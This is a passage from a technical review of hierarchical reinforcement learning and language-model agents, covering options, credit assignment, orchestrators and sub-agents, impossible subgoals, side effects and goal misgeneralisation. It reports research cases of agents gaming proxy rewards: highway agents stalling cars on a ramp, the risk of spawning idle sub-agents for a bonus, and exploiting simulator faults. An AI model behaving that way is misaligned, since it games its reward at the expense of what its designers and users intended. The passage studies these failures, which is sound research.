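| 1 cell | 92% | 75% |
| 10 cells | 32% | 75% |
| 20 cells | 5% | 55% |

Sustained exploration is far more dangerous for a robot than exploring one step at a time when a ledge is 10 or 20 cells away. Single steps are riskier when the ledge is right next to the robot, because it keeps wandering back to where it started. Sustained exploration helps an agent find distant rewards but also takes it to distant hazards, and which effect is larger depends on the environment.

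In the grid experiment by Dabney and colleagues, persistent agents reached remote states sooner, which supports one part of this argument. The experiment did not measure how much harm the agents did on the way. A direct test would give persistent and non-persistent agents the same number of steps in an environment with hazards at various distances, and count accidents as well as rewards.

Interrupting the exploring policy when it proposes a risky action could reduce the danger while still letting the agent explore widely. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes an agent with a goal-conditioned policy for exploring and a separate safety policy for getting out of danger. Before acting, the agent estimates the risk of the action that the exploring policy proposes. If the risk is above one threshold, the safety policy takes over. The exploring policy regains control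 once the estimated risk of its proposed action falls below a second threshold. If the second threshold is lower than the first, control won't switch back and forth with every small change in the estimate.

The risk estimate accounts for how well the safety policy could recover after the proposed action, so a robot may move quickly towards a wall while it still has room to brake. This only works if the safety policy can stop the robot and the estimate rises in time. Both conditions are hardest to ensure in the unfamiliar places that an exploring agent seeks out.

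### Finer control and the wrong reward

The robot that steps in and out of the corner in Liu and Jing's grid is doing what its reward encourages. But if the jump were a fault in a simulator, the designer would consider this cheating. A robot that finished every subgoal couldn't gain from the fault, because it would walk back after each jump. An action space that reduces the agent's reward can therefore also protect against a mistake in the reward or the environment.

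Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early experiment on the link between action spaces and such mistakes in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on a *proxy reward*, which only approximates what the designer wants, and also measured the true reward. They built nine pairs of proxy and true rewards across four environments, and in five of the pairs, training on the proxy led to policies with a low true reward.

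One of the environments simulates highway traffic in which an agent controls some of the cars. The true reward favours short journeys and gentle acceleration. In one task, the proxy reward replaced journey time with average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge cars from a ramp by slightly slowing the traffic. Larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp and never merge, which let the many cars already on the highway keep their speed. This raised the average speed but also the average journey time, because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

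Pan and colleagues varied the action space by rounding the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a number ε, while keeping the network size fixed. An acceleration of 0.83 becomes 1.0 if ε is 0.5, and 0.8 if ε is 0.1. As ε shrank and control became finer, the proxy reward stayed about level and the true reward fell.

Pan and colleagues treat finer control as an increase in *optimization power*, by which they mean the range of policies an agent can effectively search. But the proxy reward stayed about level as control became finer, which complicates this explanation. Agents with finer control seem to have learned different policies that did about as well on the proxy but worse on what the designers wanted. The experiment covers only one kind of action in one environment, so it doesn't show how general the effect is.

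This experiment varied how precise the actions were, not how abstract. A rounded acceleration lasts as long as an exact one and means the same thing, whereas an abstract action such as "merge behind the lorry" would cover many accelerations and refer to something a driver cares about. Such an action could raise or lower the true reward. If every available option ends with the car on the highway, the agent can't leave its cars on the ramp. If the options include "wait on the ramp", the agent can choose once what would otherwise take hundreds of separate decisions to brake, and it may find that behaviour sooner.

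An experiment on abstraction would have to compare an agent that chooses accelerations with one that chooses whole manoeuvres, keeping precision, proxy reward and amount of training the same. It would also need a third agent that repeats each acceleration for as long as a manoeuvre lasts, since otherwise the length of the actions could explain any difference. Comparing lists of manoeuvres with and without "wait on the ramp" would show how much the results depend on which options the designer includes.

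## How do language-model agents use subgoals and abstract actions?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent built on such a model can use this text to send a message, call a search engine, run a program or hand part of its work to another agent, so its actions vary greatly in size.

### Tokens, messages and delegated tasks

If a token is the primitive action, every larger unit is an abstract action. A *tool call* is a written request to run a function, such as a web search, with specific inputs.

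| Abstract action | What carries it out | Can it react to events before it ends? |
|---|---|---|
| Message or tool call | a sequence of tokens | no |
| Program | tokens, then the program's own steps | only where the program contains a check |
| Delegated task | another agent's messages and tool calls | yes |

A message resembles an action chunk because the agent receives no new observations while writing it. A task delegated to a second agent is closer to an option, because that agent sees the result of each step before choosing the next and stops when it reports back.

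Researchers differ on whether to treat the token as the lowest level of action. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) treats clicks and searches as the low level and a written list of subgoals as the high level.

Language-model agents least resemble hierarchical reinforcement learning when their levels are not trained separately. Many agents write a plan and then follow it, using one network to produce both the plan and the actions. Unlike HIRO, they have no subgoal reward to train the network to carry out the plan. They also have no stopping rule to determine when a step of the plan is over. The plan affects later actions only because it is included in the model's later input.

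A model that generates a single stream of tokens can still develop some hierarchy. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning first improved a model's low-level procedures and then its planning. Their method, HICRA, concentrates training on the tokens that express a plan, whereas standard methods train all tokens alike.

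### SayCan: choosing among a robot's skills

In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Ahn, Brohan and colleagues used a language model to choose among a robot's skills. Their system, SayCan, has a fixed list of skills with short descriptions, such as "find a sponge". The language model estimates how well each description fits as the next step in carrying out the user's instruction. A value function estimates the chance that each skill will succeed from the robot's current state. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product.

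Suppose a user asks for a sponge and there is none in view. With made-up numbers, the scores could be:

| Skill | Language model's preference | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The system uses both the language model and the success estimates to choose "find a sponge". With the language model alone, the robot would have tried to pick up a sponge it can't see, and with the success estimates alone, it would have gone to the table. When the chosen skill ends, the system adds it to the text and scores the list again.

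SayCan doesn't learn its high-level choices from the task reward. It relies on the language model's existing knowledge of everyday tasks and on skills supplied by the designers. Klissarov and colleagues cite this work as a case where an expert-defined hierarchy helps an agent generalise. SayCan also scores only the next skill, so a skill that is plausible and easy can still be a poor first step.

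### CodeAct: programs as actions

With fixed tool calls, the model usually names one tool and fills in its inputs. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, which lets the model write a short Python program instead. Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest of ten flights, and its tool looks up one price at a time. Using single tool calls, the agent makes ten requests and then compares the results, whereas a program can loop over all ten flights and return the cheapest after a single decision by the agent.

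Wang, Chen and colleagues tested 17 language models with actions written as programs and with actions written as tool calls, in either text or JSON (a common data format). They reported success rates up to 20% higher with programs. Longer actions may not be the only reason for the difference, because language models are also trained on a lot of code and may write it more reliably than a special format for tool calls.

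Programs also reintroduce the drawback of committing to a series of actions in advance. If the third flight search returns an error and the program doesn't check for errors, the program may stop or produce a wrong answer before the model can respond.

An agent can save useful programs and reuse them. In *ArCHer*, Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) mention Voyager, an agent that builds a library of actions through prompting alone. They argue that such methods can't go far beyond what the model learned in its original training, because its parameters never change.

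### ArCHer: valuing whole messages

ArCHer trains a language-model agent with reinforcement learning on two levels. One of its test tasks is Twenty Questions, where the agent has to identify a hidden word. If each question is ten tokens long, a method that treats tokens as actions has to pass credit back through 200 decisions. Treating each question as one action reduces this to 20 decisions, but there are far too many possible questions to compare them all.

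ArCHer uses whole messages to estimate values and tokens to improve the policy. Its *critic*, the part that estimates values, works with two quantities. Q(s, a) is the value of sending message a after conversation s, and V(s) is the value of the conversation before the agent has chosen a message. Training moves them towards these targets:

Q(s, a) → r + γV(s′)

V(s) → the average of Q(s, a) over messages the current policy would write

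The difference between them, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the *advantage*. It measures how much better a message is than the policy's average message. The policy's parameters then change in proportion to

A(s, a) × Σ ∇log π(tokenᵢ | s, earlier tokens in the message)

Every token in a message therefore gets the same credit. In Twenty Questions, the agent loses one point each turn until it guesses the word. Suppose V(s) is −12. The question "Is it an animal?" rules out many words and has a value of −10, so its advantage is +2. The question "Is it a pencil?" rules out only one word and has a value of −13, so its advantage is −1. Training makes the tokens of the first question more likely and those of the second less likely. Both begin with "Is it", so the two changes partly cancel for those tokens, and training mostly affects the words that differ.

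The critic learns from conversations with the environment and can reuse old ones. The token policy learns only from the critic's evaluations, so it can train on new messages without sending them to anyone. However, ArCHer has no high-level policy. Its upper level evaluates messages but never sets subgoals, so it is a method for hierarchical credit assignment more than for planning.

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues also prove bounds on the error in the estimated advantages. The bound for a token-level critic is larger by a factor of γ√L, where L is the maximum number of tokens in a message. With γ = 0.95 and L = 64, the factor is 7.6. These are worst-case bounds, so the difference in practice can be smaller.

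The main ArCHer experiments used GPT-2, a language model with about 100 million parameters. The tasks included Twenty Questions, an easier version of it with only ten possible words, a city-guessing game, a text-based detective game and WebShop, a simulated online shop. ArCHer did best on all of these except the detective game, where it matched the best earlier method.

In Twenty Questions, ArCHer reached an average score of −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples, while PPO needed more than 100,000. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that trains on fresh experience and then discards it. The hundredfold difference therefore reflects both ArCHer's message-level values and its reuse of data. In the city game, ArCHer became unstable when it could train only on its 48 most recent games.

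Like ArCHer, the earlier method CHAI estimates the value of whole messages and reuses old data, but it only picks the best of five messages written by a frozen policy. CHAI improved faster than ArCHer at first but often ended up worse, which suggests that good message values help more when the token policy can learn from them.

A model with 7 billion parameters learned the ten-word game much faster than GPT-2. But in WebShop, GPT-2 trained with ArCHer did better than GPT-3.5, a stronger model given carefully written prompts.

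### HiPER: learning when to change the subgoal

In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to set subgoals that last for several turns. They had noticed that successful agents without a hierarchy already worked in stages, such as finding a cup, cleaning it and putting it away. But these agents also abandoned unfinished stages or kept repeating actions that had no effect.

At every turn, a HiPER agent writes whether to keep or switch its subgoal, what the current subgoal is, and an action such as "open the cabinet". The subgoal works like an option, and the switch decision works like its stopping rule. The agent can write any subgoal instead of choosing from a list. A single language model produces all three parts, and it learns from the task's outcome without a separate reward for reaching subgoals.

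HiPER's main contribution is how it divides the credit for that outcome. For the choice of subgoal, the basic learning signal follows the update for options, with R as the discounted reward over the k turns until the next switch:

R + γᵏ V_high(s′) − V_high(s)

V_high(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal. Suppose "find a cup" takes four turns and earns no reward, the discount factor γ is 0.95, and V_high rises from 0.40 to 0.70. The signal is 0.95⁴ × 0.70 − 0.40, or about +0.17, so the agent becomes more likely to choose this subgoal in similar situations. The full estimate also includes signals from later subgoals, with adjustable weights.

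HiPER uses a second value, V_low(s, o), to assess individual actions. This is the expected return while subgoal o is active, and each action gets credit for raising it. HiPER judges the last action before a switch by V_high in the state it leads to, so the agent also learns to finish a subgoal in a good position for the next one. Dietterich's robot lacked such a signal when it left the room through the nearer door and then had further to walk.

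The switch decision depends on

V_high(s) − V_low(s, o)

If choosing a new subgoal is worth 0.60 and continuing with the current one is worth 0.70, the difference is −0.10 and training makes a switch less likely. Continuing can have the higher value because V_high averages over all the subgoals the model might write, including poor ones. HiPER therefore avoids option-critic's bias towards stopping. During training, the agents switched subgoals more often at first and later kept each one for several turns.

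Peng and colleagues compared HiPER with other methods, including three strong ones, PPO, GRPO and GiGPO. GRPO makes several attempts at the same task and compares their total rewards. GiGPO also compares actions that different attempts took in the same state. The table shows success rates in percent for a model with 7 billion parameters. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text.

| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
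|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 19.5 |
| PPO | 82.8 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 85.4 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 90.8 | 75.2 |
| HiPER | 97.4 | 83.3 |

HiPER also learned faster than PPO and GRPO. It passed 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, while the other two needed about 140.

### Better credit or a better prompt?

The competing agents used ReAct, a prompt that instructs the model to reason in words before each action but doesn't require a lasting subgoal, so part of HiPER's lead could come from its prompt. To check this, Peng and colleagues retrained and retested the other methods with HiPER's prompt, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld.

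| Training method | ReAct prompt | HiPER's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| PPO | 68.2 | 81.3 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| HiPER | – | 95.3 |

PPO is the closest comparison to HiPER because both use the same kind of update. Of the 27.1-point gain from ordinary PPO to HiPER, 13.1 points came with the new prompt and 14.0 with hierarchical credit assignment. The prompt lowered the untrained model's success rate and helped only after PPO had trained the model to use it. PPO with this prompt is already reinforcement learning over subgoals, but it assigns credit as if there were only one level.

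The comparison with GiGPO gives weaker evidence for hierarchical credit assignment. HiPER leads by 4.2 points when both methods use the same prompt, but GiGPO's results varied by almost as much, about 3.6 points, across three runs. HiPER's apparent advantage on longer tasks, which require moving two objects, disappeared once both methods wrote subgoals. GiGPO rose from 76.4% to 92.9% on these tasks with the new prompt, slightly above HiPER's 91.3%.

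These were also small models by 2026 standards. A stronger model may already keep track of its subgoals and gain less from the method, or it may set better subgoals and gain more. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) keeps HiPER's agent and credit assignment but addresses its unstable boundaries between subgoals.

### Training a model to delegate

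An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task among other agents, called sub-agents, and combines their results. *SwarmBench* (2026) uses the term "agent swarm" for a system whose orchestrator creates sub-agents during the task, gives them different roles and tools, and can run them in parallel. Such an orchestrator writes its own abstract actions as it works. Each action starts with instructions that guide a sub-agent's behaviour and ends when the sub-agent reports back.

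An orchestrator can delegate without any special training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) covers several industrial systems but identifies only one, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, whose developers explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude Code also offers sub-agents, but the survey does not count this as evidence that Anthropic trained its orchestrator the same way.

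The *Kimi K2.5* technical report (2026) describes two tools for delegation. One creates a sub-agent from a name and instructions. The other gives the sub-agent a task, and the sub-agent returns a single message when it finishes.

Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are frozen copies of the model from earlier in its training, and the orchestrator treats their answers as observations. If both levels learned together, the final answer alone wouldn't show which sub-agents had done well or badly. Freezing the sub-agents also removes most of the non-stationarity that HIRO had to correct for. Some change remains, since training starts with small sub-agents and later moves to larger ones. But frozen sub-agents can't learn to handle the orchestrator's requests better.

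The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the agent for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it tended to settle into doing everything alone. But an agent can collect this bonus by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second term, r_finish, rewards completed subtasks. The last term, r_perf, measures how well the agent solved the whole task. The developers gradually reduce λ₁ and λ₂, the weights on the first two terms, to zero during training, which leaves only the reward for the whole task.

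They also limit the agent's time, which they measure in *critical steps*. For each stage of the work, this measure adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest sub-agent:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three sub-agents, which take 8, 10 and 12 steps. The agents take 31 steps in total, but the stage counts as only 13 critical steps: the orchestrator's one plus the slowest sub-agent's 12. If the work is divided unevenly and the sub-agents take 2, 3 and 25 steps, the total is still 31, but the critical steps rise to 26. The limit on critical steps therefore encourages an even division of work. It does little to discourage waste, because an extra sub-agent adds no critical steps unless it is the slowest.

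The training tasks included broad searches and large sets of documents that a single agent would struggle to get through within its limits. No prompt included an instruction to work in parallel. The model's accuracy and its use of parallel sub-agents both increased during training.

### What the swarm gained

The next table compares a single Kimi K2.5 agent with the swarm. BrowseComp contains questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and WideSearch requires collecting many pieces of information. Moonshot built the third test itself, and its tasks suit parallel work.

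| Test | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent, and this advantage grew as the target score rose.

Much of the difference on BrowseComp may come from the limit on how much text a language model can read at once. In the single-agent test, any task that exceeded this limit counted as a failure. When the single agent could instead discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9, which reduced the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. Each sub-agent has a separate memory and passes back only its result, so delegation is partly another way around this limit.

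The swarm could also take more steps in total. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator had up to 15 steps and each sub-agent up to 100, so ten sub-agents could take 1,000 steps between them. Neither comparison isolates what reinforcement learning added to the orchestrator. That would require testing the model before and after this training with the same delegation tools and the same total number of steps.

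Results with an off-the-shelf orchestrator show why such a test matters. In *SwarmResearch* (2026), an orchestrator guides coding agents through open-ended optimisation problems. With the same budget of $50 per problem, the system outperformed CORAL, another multi-agent system, on 10 of 15 problems and tied on 2. In a separate experiment, the orchestrator could decide only which earlier solution the next sub-agent should build on, and could not give it instructions. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this role because MiniMax-M2.5, the model behind the sub-agents, struggled with it. The choice of model can therefore matter even when the orchestrator makes only one kind of decision. Claude may also have learned to delegate during its training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of greater capability from that of more practice at this kind of work.

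## How do self-chosen subgoals go wrong?

An agent can choose or pursue subgoals badly even if it has no hidden plan. It may aim for something impossible, reach a reasonable subgoal in a way that spoils the task, or skilfully pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

### Impossible subgoals

Some agents pick their subgoals from imagined states. A network called the *generator* learns from past experience to propose states the agent might aim for, and a planner chooses the one that seems to lead to the most reward. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the generator proposes states the agent cannot reach.

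Their main test environment is a grid with a sword, a shield and a monster. The agent moves one cell at a time between patches of lava, and touching the lava ends the episode. It earns a reward only if it reaches the monster with both items, and reaching the monster without them also ends the episode. The agent can't drop items, so if we write its possessions as a pair (sword, shield), it can go from (0, 0) to (1, 0) or (0, 1), and from either to (1, 1), but never back.

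Suppose the agent holds only the sword, so it is at (1, 0). The generator could propose three kinds of subgoal:

| Imagined subgoal | Kind of state | Can the agent reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shield's cell with both items | reachable | yes |
| A grid with no agent in it | does not exist | never |
| Standing beside the sword with only the shield | no longer reachable | not from here |

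The last row describes a real state, which the agent could have reached if it had picked up the shield first. Whether the agent can reach such a subgoal therefore depends on its current state.

The planner scores each subgoal by adding the reward the agent would collect on the way and the discounted value of the state where it would end up. If the planner assumes the agent will arrive, an impossible subgoal can score higher than any real one. Suppose an agent with both items is ten steps from the monster by a path around the lava. The generator proposes a state in which the agent stands in a nonexistent gap in the lava, which would shorten the trip to four steps. If reaching the monster is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the real path has a value of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the imaginary one has a value of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The planner therefore sends the low-level policy towards the imaginary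 gap. Zhao and colleagues call such plans delusional.

In an agent called Skipper, about 3% of the subgoals its generator proposed were states that do not exist, and about 5% were states the agent could no longer reach. These rates are low, but a planner compares many proposals and picks the one with the highest estimated value, so one overvalued proposal is enough to mislead it. If 8% of proposals are impossible, independently of one another, a set of 30 contains at least one impossible proposal in 92% of cases (1 − 0.92³⁰).

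Another agent, LEAP, plans a sequence of subgoals, so one impossible subgoal ruins the plan. Skipper keeps other candidate subgoals to fall back on. LEAP failed so often on 12-by-12 grids that the researchers could not analyse its results properly, so they tested it on 8-by-8 grids instead.

### Why relabelled experience is not enough

Goal-conditioned agents often use relabelling, which treats outcomes they reached as goals, to learn which states they can reach. This teaches them a lot about possible goals but very little about impossible ones.

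Suppose that in one episode the agent picks up the sword and then the shield, passing through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The "future" strategy gives a step taken at (1, 0) substitute goals that the agent reached later in the episode, so the training data never pair this step with a goal at (0, 1). If the planner later needs the distance from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the network has to extrapolate from pairs that look similar. A grid where only the sword is missing looks much like one where only the shield is missing, so the network could easily estimate a few steps even though (0, 1) can't be reached from (1, 0).

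Schaul and colleagues' value function generalised in the same way, letting an agent reach goals in a room where it had not been trained to reach any. This worked because those goals were reachable.

An agent can also draw substitute goals from the whole episode, including earlier states, so a step at (1, 0) may be given the goal (0, 0), which the agent cannot return to. But a step at (1, 0) is never given the goal (0, 1), because no single episode contains both, or a goal that doesn't exist, because no such state is ever recorded. Zhao and colleagues point out that more training of the same kind won't correct the resulting errors.

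### Learning to reject a subgoal

Their solution is a *feasibility evaluator*, a separate network that estimates how many steps the agent's current policy would need to reach a subgoal. It learns from the agent's recorded steps and requires almost no change to the agent itself. If D(s, g) is the number of steps from state s to subgoal g, a step from s to s′ leads to the update

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

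with two special cases:

- D(s′, g) = 0 if s′ satisfies the subgoal.
- D(s′, g) = ∞ if the episode ends in s′ without satisfying it.

For a reachable subgoal, the estimates settle at 1 in the state just before it, 2 in the state before that, and so on. For an impossible subgoal, they never settle because no state has an estimate fixed at 0. If the agent moves back and forth between two cells that both start with an estimate of 4, the updates produce 5, then 6, then 7, and the estimates keep rising without anyone having to label the subgoal as impossible.

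The evaluator outputs a probability for each number of steps up to a maximum, which was 16 in the experiments. The last entry also covers longer trips and subgoals the agent never reaches. Suppose the evaluator gives a subgoal a probability of 0.2 for three steps, 0.6 for four steps and 0.2 for the last entry. The agent has an estimated 80% chance of arriving within four steps. For an impossible subgoal, almost all the probability should move to the last entry, and the planner can reject it. A reachable subgoal 20 steps away would also fall in the last entry, so the maximum has to be large enough for the distances the planner works with.

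The update can only identify impossible subgoals that appear in the training data, so Zhao and colleagues add two kinds of examples. One pairs a recorded step with a state the generator has just proposed, which may not exist. The other pairs a recorded step with a state from a different episode on the same grid. If the agent once picked up the shield first, its states at (0, 1) can now serve as goals for steps at (1, 0), and the estimated distance to them rises.

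In the standard mixture, half the examples take their goals from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes and a quarter from the generator's proposals. The evaluator needs many examples from the same episode because nearby, reachable subgoals matter most to the agent. If the evaluator wrongly rejects these subgoals, the agent may choose riskier ones.

A subgoal can also describe a set of states, such as "within one cell of the shield". Zhao and colleagues prove that the impossible states in such a set make no difference to whether the agent can reach the set. The planner should therefore reject the subgoal only if every state in the set is out of reach.

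After the evaluator rejects a subgoal, the agent can generate another or explore at random. Hierarchical Actor-Critic's subgoal testing also discourages unreachable subgoals, but only after the agent has tried and failed to reach them, which could mean walking into lava. SayCan's success estimates work more like the evaluator, because they lower a skill's score before the robot tries it, for example when the sponge it would pick up is absent.

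### What the evaluator changed

Zhao and colleagues trained Skipper on 50 fixed grids for 1.5 million steps and tested it on new grids with different amounts of lava. In each test, the agent started far from the monster with neither item. Over 20 training runs, agents with the evaluator chose impossible subgoals significantly less often and did better on the new grids. LEAP also improved. The paper plots these effects as curves without percentages, which show the direction of the benefit but not its exact size.

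The best mixture of training examples depended on the environment. On the sword-and-shield grids, Skipper did best with examples from other episodes and none from the generator, because states that were no longer reachable were the main problem. In a second environment, the agent held both items from the start, which removed this problem, and Skipper did best when half the examples came from the generator.

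Impossible states can also impair an agent's performance when it never uses them as subgoals. Dyna, an older type of planning agent, imagines the next state after an action and updates its values as if it had reached that state. The researchers cancelled the update whenever the evaluator estimated less than a 5% chance of reaching the imagined state in one step. This improved Dyna's performance significantly in both environments.

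All these environments are small grids, where the researchers could calculate exactly which states were reachable. They also added the evaluator to DreamerV2, a more modern agent that can learn from images, but lacked the computing power to obtain full results. An evaluator for such an agent also needs a rule for when two states count as the same. This rule is simple on a grid but much harder to define when an agent's internal description of a situation rarely repeats exactly.

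### A subgoal reached at the task's expense

A reachable subgoal can still cause harm, depending on how the low-level policy reaches it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) compares the top level of a hierarchy, which has this problem with the sub-agents below it, to people who may fear that an agent's actions don't serve their real goals. This is an analogy, not an experimental result.

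The same paper gives another example of how the problem could arise, in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase stands in the way. Suppose the task's reward is −1 for each step and −20 for breaking the vase. The direct route takes 10 steps and breaks the vase, while a 14-step detour leaves it intact. The high-level policy sets the far side of the room as the subgoal, and the low-level policy receives −1 per step until the robot gets there.

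| Route | Steps | Total subgoal reward | Total task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | −10 | −10 − 20 = −30 |
| Detour | 14 | −14 | −14 |

The low-level policy takes the direct route because −10 is better than −14, so the task return is −30 instead of −14. With more training, the policy breaks the vase more reliably. As with Dietterich's two doors, the low-level policy is optimal for its own reward, but that reward leaves out something that matters to the task.

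The high-level policy can solve the problem by setting a waypoint. Suppose a point beside the vase is 6 steps from the start and 8 steps from the far side, and the shortest route on each stretch avoids the vase. If the high-level policy chooses this point first, the low-level policy still takes the shortest route to each subgoal, but goes around the vase, for a task return of −14. The high-level policy can learn this from the task reward alone, because it receives −14 with the waypoint and −30 without it. During training, however, the robot may break several vases before the high-level policy learns to use the waypoint. The waypoint must also be expressible as a subgoal, and if it is too far from the next one, the low-level policy may take another harmful shortcut between them.

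The other solution is to pass the cost down. If the subgoal reward also includes −20 for breaking the vase, the low-level policy compares −30 with −14 and takes the detour without a waypoint. A smaller penalty c may not be enough. The detour is better for the low-level policy only if

10 + c > 14

so c has to be greater than 4. If c is only 3, the direct route still looks better, at −13 against −14.

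FeUdal Networks instead pass down a share, α, of the whole task reward. The robot's direct route then has a value of −10 − 30α and the detour −14 − 14α, so the detour is better only if α is greater than 0.25. With a share of 0.1, the low-level policy would still break the vase, even though its reward includes part of the penalty for doing so.

Passing down a cost also requires the low-level policy to observe what causes it. If its state description omits the vase, nothing the policy observes signals the penalty in advance, much like the fuel penalty in Dietterich's taxi task. The policy may learn to avoid a certain cell in one room, but that won't help it avoid a vase in a different place in the next room.

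### When both levels leave out the same cost

These solutions work only if the task reward penalises breaking the vase. If the designer forgot to include that penalty, the direct route has a task return of −10 and the detour −14, so breaking the vase scores higher at both levels. Amodei and colleagues observe that a designer can penalise breaking one vase but may not be able to list every possible disruption, such as damaging a wall or shorting out a socket.

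"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses a general penalty for a robot that changes its environment, but the penalty is hard to define. If it measures how far a room is from its original state, the robot has a reason to stop other people from changing the room. The designer could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always harmless or well defined, for example when the robot is already carrying a heavy box.

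Another proposal is to learn a penalty for side effects across many tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over furniture, so Amodei and colleagues suggest training the part that measures side effects separately from the part that handles the task. This seems to suit a hierarchy, where many tasks may use the same navigation skill. If that skill is trained only for speed, it could repeat the same damage in every task that uses it. Teaching it to protect furniture could prevent that damage in all of them.

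Language-model agents can face the same problem when they delegate. Suppose a user asks an orchestrator for a hotel near the station for under €100, and the orchestrator tells a sub-agent only to find the hotel nearest the station. The sub-agent can complete its task and return a room for €250. To avoid this, the orchestrator could pass the price limit on to the sub-agent, or first ask for a list of hotels under €100, which would work like a waypoint.

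### The wrong goal, pursued with skill

Even with a correct reward, an agent can learn a goal its designers did not intend and pursue it competently in a new situation. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. In the best-known example, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the case to distinguish this problem from a badly chosen reward. The agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin, but it learned to go to the end of the level, because in training reaching the end almost always coincided with collecting the coin. When the two no longer coincided, the agent still headed for the end.

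In the coin game, the reward was right, but the training levels did too little to favour one goal over the other. In the highway experiment by Pan and colleagues, the proxy reward itself favoured blocking the ramp. Both problems can occur in the same system.

An agent that performs poorly in a new environment may have lost its skills rather than misgeneralised its goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this in a game in which a mouse collects keys and opens chests. In the test levels, the mouse can reach at most three chests, so carrying more than three keys suggests that it values keys too much. The number of keys it carried followed the same trends as its failures on the real task. The researchers conclude that the mouse was still capable but used its skills to collect keys. Collecting keys is a useful subgoal while there are chests left to open,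 but the mouse continued beyond that point.

### Goals that outlast their training

The coin and keys examples both raise the general question of which goal an agent will pursue when its training is consistent with more than one. Brown and Young (2026) studied this question in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent saw the maze as an image and received a reward for reaching an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object for 3 million steps. The other 96 then trained on a second object for another 3 million.

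The researchers next placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a new colour or shape, 100 times each. Training gave the agents no basis for choosing between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic.

To find out, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent. They turned the difference between two objects' scores into the probability that the agent would choose one over the other, using the same formula that MaestroMotif uses for its rewards. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and the scores then correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even in situations they had never trained for.

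These preferences depended on more than the latest goal. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents still placed some value on the first goal's features after the second stage, even if the second goal shared none of them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and the new one less. For example, an agent trained on a black cross and then on a red cross would value crosses more and red less than if the first goal had not been a cross. This is probably because an agent already drawn to crosses collects the second reward without learning much about red. Reversing the order of two such goals could noticeably change the final preferences.

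Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It tracks a few numbers, which change during simulated training in whatever direction would raise the reward. The model fitted the maze agents well and could predict the effects of types of training it had not been fitted to. Developers could use a similar tool to spot an unwanted goal in a larger agent before deploying it, but the maze results don't show that a few numbers would be enough to predict a larger agent's preferences.

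### What this means for agents that set subgoals

The maze agents are flat and don't take a goal as an input. But the high-level policy in a hierarchy also learns from rewards, so it could learn the wrong goal in the same way. In the coin game, it might always set "reach the end of the level" as the subgoal because this led to every success in training. A competent low-level policy would then get the agent there faster but wouldn't correct the subgoal.

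Goal-conditioned policies can also misinterpret the goals they receive. If every red goal in training was a cross and every black goal was a diamond, the policy could succeed by using only shape. When given a red diamond as its goal, it would then go to any diamond, including a black one. Varying shape and colour independently in training would reveal this mistake, but a designer has to think of the distinction first.

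Zhao (2025) argues in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that a feasibility evaluator also reduces goal misgeneralisation, because the planner follows fewer bad subgoals. This holds for impossible subgoals, but the end of a level is reachable, so an accurate evaluator would accept it. The solutions for the vase wouldn't help either, because a high-level policy that has learned the wrong goal can choose safe waypoints and still miss the coin.

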